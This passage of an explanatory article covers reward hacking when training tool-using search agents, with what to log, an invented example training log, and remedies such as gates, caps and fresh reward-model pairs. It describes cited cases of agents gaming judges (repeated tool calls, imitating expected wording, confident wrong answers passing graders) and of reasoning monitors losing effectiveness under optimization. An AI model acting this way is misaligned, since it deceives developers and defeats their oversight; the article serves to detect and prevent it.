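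Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this slow growth well, but they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so 8.9 nats is not a usable limit for AutoTraj. Collecting more of the same pairs before training is an inefficient way to make a long run safe.

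Optimizing against an imperfect reward model does not always reduce true performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned score that exceeds the true one by the same amount everywhere. It still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they favor behaviour the policy can easily produce more of.

### Evidence from tool-using agents

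The newer evidence on tool-using agents consists mostly of single comparisons and particular exploits, and it includes no full curve like the one from Gao and colleagues. The closest equivalent is the SWE-RM experiment, in which an agent trained on the learned score alone improved quickly at first, then fell behind one whose reward also included test results.

Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with other judges, including CUAJudge, as the reward for training computer-use agents. When they trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with CUAJudge, it succeeded on 24.5% of test tasks, compared with 22.9% when the reward came from the benchmark's own rules. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 25.1% with CUAJudge and 30.2% with the rules. Their repeated runs imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for each difference, so the first may be chance but the second probably isn't. A judge that is safe for one policy may therefore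 be a poor reward for another.

Tools also give the policy more ways to influence its score. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) notes that a search agent chooses the information sources that later determine its reward. An AutoTraj policy could learn to run searches whose results look relevant to the reward model, whether or not the policy uses them.

Reward hacking also occurs in models trained without a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two related DeepSeek models on identical tool-use tasks and found substantially more hacking by R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning but no learned reward model, than by DeepSeek-V3. Removing the trajectory score would therefore remove only one target for exploitation.

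### What to log

In course slides, Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing, so the run looks healthy, while performance on separate evaluations peaks and then falls. A developer can see this only by recording each part of the reward separately and regularly testing the policy on queries held out of training.

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average trajectory score, before weighting, cutting or capping | Rises while accuracy stands still |
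| Answer accuracy on held-out queries | Stalls or falls |
| Tokens per attempt | A steady move in one direction with no gain in accuracy |
| Tool calls per query, with exact repeats counted separately | More calls without more right answers, or hardly any calls |
| Share of groups in which all answers earn the same reward | Rises while accuracy stands still |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Grows faster than accuracy |
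| Share of attempts that express doubt, and accuracy with and without it | Doubt disappears but errors don't |

Many training programs report KL per token. The formulas above use total KL, which is the per-token value multiplied by the number of tokens the policy wrote. For example, 0.03 nats per token over 250 tokens is 7.5 nats.

Here is an invented log for a run like AutoTraj's, tested on 500 held-out queries:

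| Step | Trajectory score | Accuracy | Tokens | Tool calls | Groups with equal answer rewards | KL (nats) | Attempts with doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 41% | 310 | 1.8 | 38% | 0 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 47% | 290 | 1.7 | 41% | 2 | 12% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 49% | 240 | 1.4 | 46% | 5 | 4% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 49% | 180 | 0.9 | 55% | 12 | 1% |
| 400 | 3.1 | 46% | 150 | 0.6 | 63% | 21 | 0% |

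Up to step 200, the score and the accuracy rise together, and the attempts become shorter without apparent harm. After that, the score doubles while accuracy falls from 49% to 46%. The fall could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the stronger warning is that accuracy didn't rise with the score.

The other columns show a possible cause. By step 400, the agent makes fewer than one tool call per query, so it must answer many questions from memory. Its answers to the same query also agree more often, including when they are wrong, but they aren't right more often. As more groups agree on a right answer, the reward model gains influence while its scores become less reliable.

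Before changing anything, the developer should read a sample of attempts at the same queries from steps 200 and 400, without knowing which step each attempt came from. If the later attempts skip searches they needed, the developer should return the run to step 200. Lowering the weight of the trajectory score would do little in groups where every answer is right, because the weight cancels there.

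Rising accuracy can also hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned visual rewards for robots, found cases in which overall task success increased while one kind of failure became more common. For a search agent, it would make sense to count unsupported claims, misquoted sources and ignored tool errors separately.

### Exploits and their causes

**Needless tool calls.** Evaluators often treat more tool use as more help, as the tests on Plan-RewardBench showed, so a policy can earn a higher score by searching for things it already knows. But the reward model isn't always the cause. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B on answer correctness alone raised its tool-call turns from 2.2 to 6.8. Such a reward doesn't penalize extra calls, which occasionally help. To tell the two causes apart, a developer needs to compare the results with those of a run trained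 only on answer correctness.

**Clipped reasoning.** AutoTraj is more likely to make trajectories too short than too long, because its labels treat the shortest correct trajectory as ideal. The policy can raise its score by skipping a pointless search, but also by skipping a check it needed. Accuracy should drop first on hard queries, so it is worth logging accuracy on those queries separately.

If a reward model gives credit for blind retries, an agent can easily raise its score by repeating a call. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a criterion that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and describes how an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

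*Learning to Present* (2026) reports an extreme example from an agent that was supposed to make slides. At one checkpoint, the agent called its slide-review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool always returned a success signal, so the agent still received a small reward of 0.35. The paper recommends a penalty or diminishing returns for calling tools that only report on the current state.

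A policy can also raise its score by copying the language of good work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment in which a changed prompt raised an agent's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected words, but the agent did not become more precise at finding defects. In AutoTraj, confident wording is the most open to this kind of imitation.

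### When words of doubt disappear

AutoTraj's labels penalize words such as "maybe" and "recheck". Fine-tuning already discourages the policy from using these words before reinforcement learning begins, because none of the examples it imitates contains any of them. The trajectory score probably discourages them further, since the answer-only agent seems to have used them more often.

This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to judge how sure the agent is. Suppose an agent expresses doubt in 40% of its attempts, and is right in half of those and in 80% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 68%. A reader who checks only the doubtful attempts will find 20 of the 32 errors in every 100 attempts. If training removes the expressions of doubt without changing the answers, accuracy is still 68%, but every attempt looks equally confident and the reader no longer knows which ones to check. The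 error rate among confident attempts has risen from 20% to 32%.

In theory, AutoTraj's gate should reduce this effect. Only answers that earn some credit get the bonus, so expressing doubt doesn't lower the reward for an entirely wrong answer. An ideal policy would learn to express doubt only when it is likely to fail, which would make the words more informative. In practice, the policy writes "maybe" before the outcome is known, and a general habit of avoiding the word is easier to learn.

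Confident wording can also deceive a judge. In an April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its training monitor detected about 90% of the known reward hacks it was tested on. The hacks it did not reliably detect included one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

The remedy is to change the labels. A judge can check whether the agent had a reason for doubt and then did something useful about it, instead of penalising the word "recheck".

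### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

The loss of doubt words is one case of a wider concern that, if a reward depends on how the reasoning looks, training can make the reasoning a less faithful record of what the model is doing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward could improve agents when the optimisation was light. But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such a monitor can become much less effective with more optimisation.

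OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that unpunished reasoning tends to stay informative because training favors whatever thoughts help the model reach a good answer, and the model has no incentive to disguise them. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it does not generally train its models to make their reasoning look any particular way. It also disclosed that, because of a technical error, the reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, with uncertain effects. According to the brokerage Webull, a later Anthropic report put the figure at 2.7% or more for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

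AutoTraj's reward model takes the reasoning as input by design. A developer could instead score only the tool calls, their results and the answer. Leaving out the reasoning would remove the direct reward for sounding confident, and the similar test in *AgentRM* suggests that it may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Even if the reasoning is hidden from the reward model, training still puts some pressure on it, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, including the reasoning. The reward model would also lose information. If an agent makes a sensible search, ignores the result and guesses the right year, its calls look the same as those of an agent that read the page. *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect reward hacking far better than one that sees only actions and outputs.

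One compromise is to let a separate judge read the reasoning but keep its verdicts out of the reward. Anthropic treats its monitors like a test set, using them to find problems and trace the cause but not training directly against them. In an AutoTraj run, such a judge could review a few hundred attempts at each checkpoint.

### Remedies

Some direct evidence supports **gates**. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model that itself uses tools, and rewards its tool use only when its final judgment is correct. The model searched too much without this gate, and too little when rewarded only for the outcome. A gate mainly protects accuracy and does not prevent exploitation among rollouts whose answers are all correct.

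**Caps** limit what the policy can gain from extreme scores. The evidence for them is indirect, since it comes from HERO, where a narrow score range worked far better than training on the raw score alone. AutoTraj's cap is too high to have this effect. A better cap would be near the top of the scores that good held-out trajectories receive, so that the policy gains nothing by going beyond the reward model's training data.

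Gao and colleagues found that **a penalty for drifting** from the starting model helped surprisingly little. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used PPO, not GRPO.

KL is also a poor measure of harm. If the starting model expresses doubt in 22% of its attempts, a policy that eliminates those attempts and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest has a KL divergence from the starting model of only $-\log 0.78 = 0.25$ nats. A KL penalty would do little to prevent this, but it could discourage a large and useful change in how the agent searches.

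**Using several reward models** helps when their errors differ. *Helping or Herding?* found that combining them reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models can share errors. For example, reward models trained from different seeds on AutoTraj's pairs may disagree about unfamiliar text, but all of them will have learned from labels that penalize "recheck". Models trained on pairs made in different ways should offer more protection.

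**Fresh pairs** address distribution shift most directly. A developer pauses the run, collects and labels current rollouts, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance among $k$ successive reward models adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. In the earlier example, the gain had fallen to zero at $d = 7.39$. With one refresh halfway, the formula predicts a gain of about 2.6 at that distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the benefit of refreshing shrinks with each round.

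For AutoTraj, new pairs would also need to be labeled differently. If the same formula grades the current policy's rollouts, the reward model will learn from the kind of text the policy now produces but keep the same bias against doubt. Having people or a stronger model judge pairs of correct rollouts from the current policy would do more to correct that bias.

**Fixed checks** suit exploits that a program can recognise. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives a step −1 for faults such as consecutive repeats or commands that do nothing, and 0 otherwise. The checks never give a positive reward, so the policy cannot collect points by satisfying them. According to the paper, they largely prevent the most common exploits seen in its experiments. However, they can only penalise faults that someone has thought of.

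**Stopping early** is the easiest remedy and needs no change to the reward. The developer saves regular checkpoints, keeps the one with the best held-out accuracy, and tests it on a second held-out set, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. In the invented log, steps 200 and 300 tie at 49%. Step 200 is the better choice because its agent still searches more often and has moved less than half as far from the starting model.
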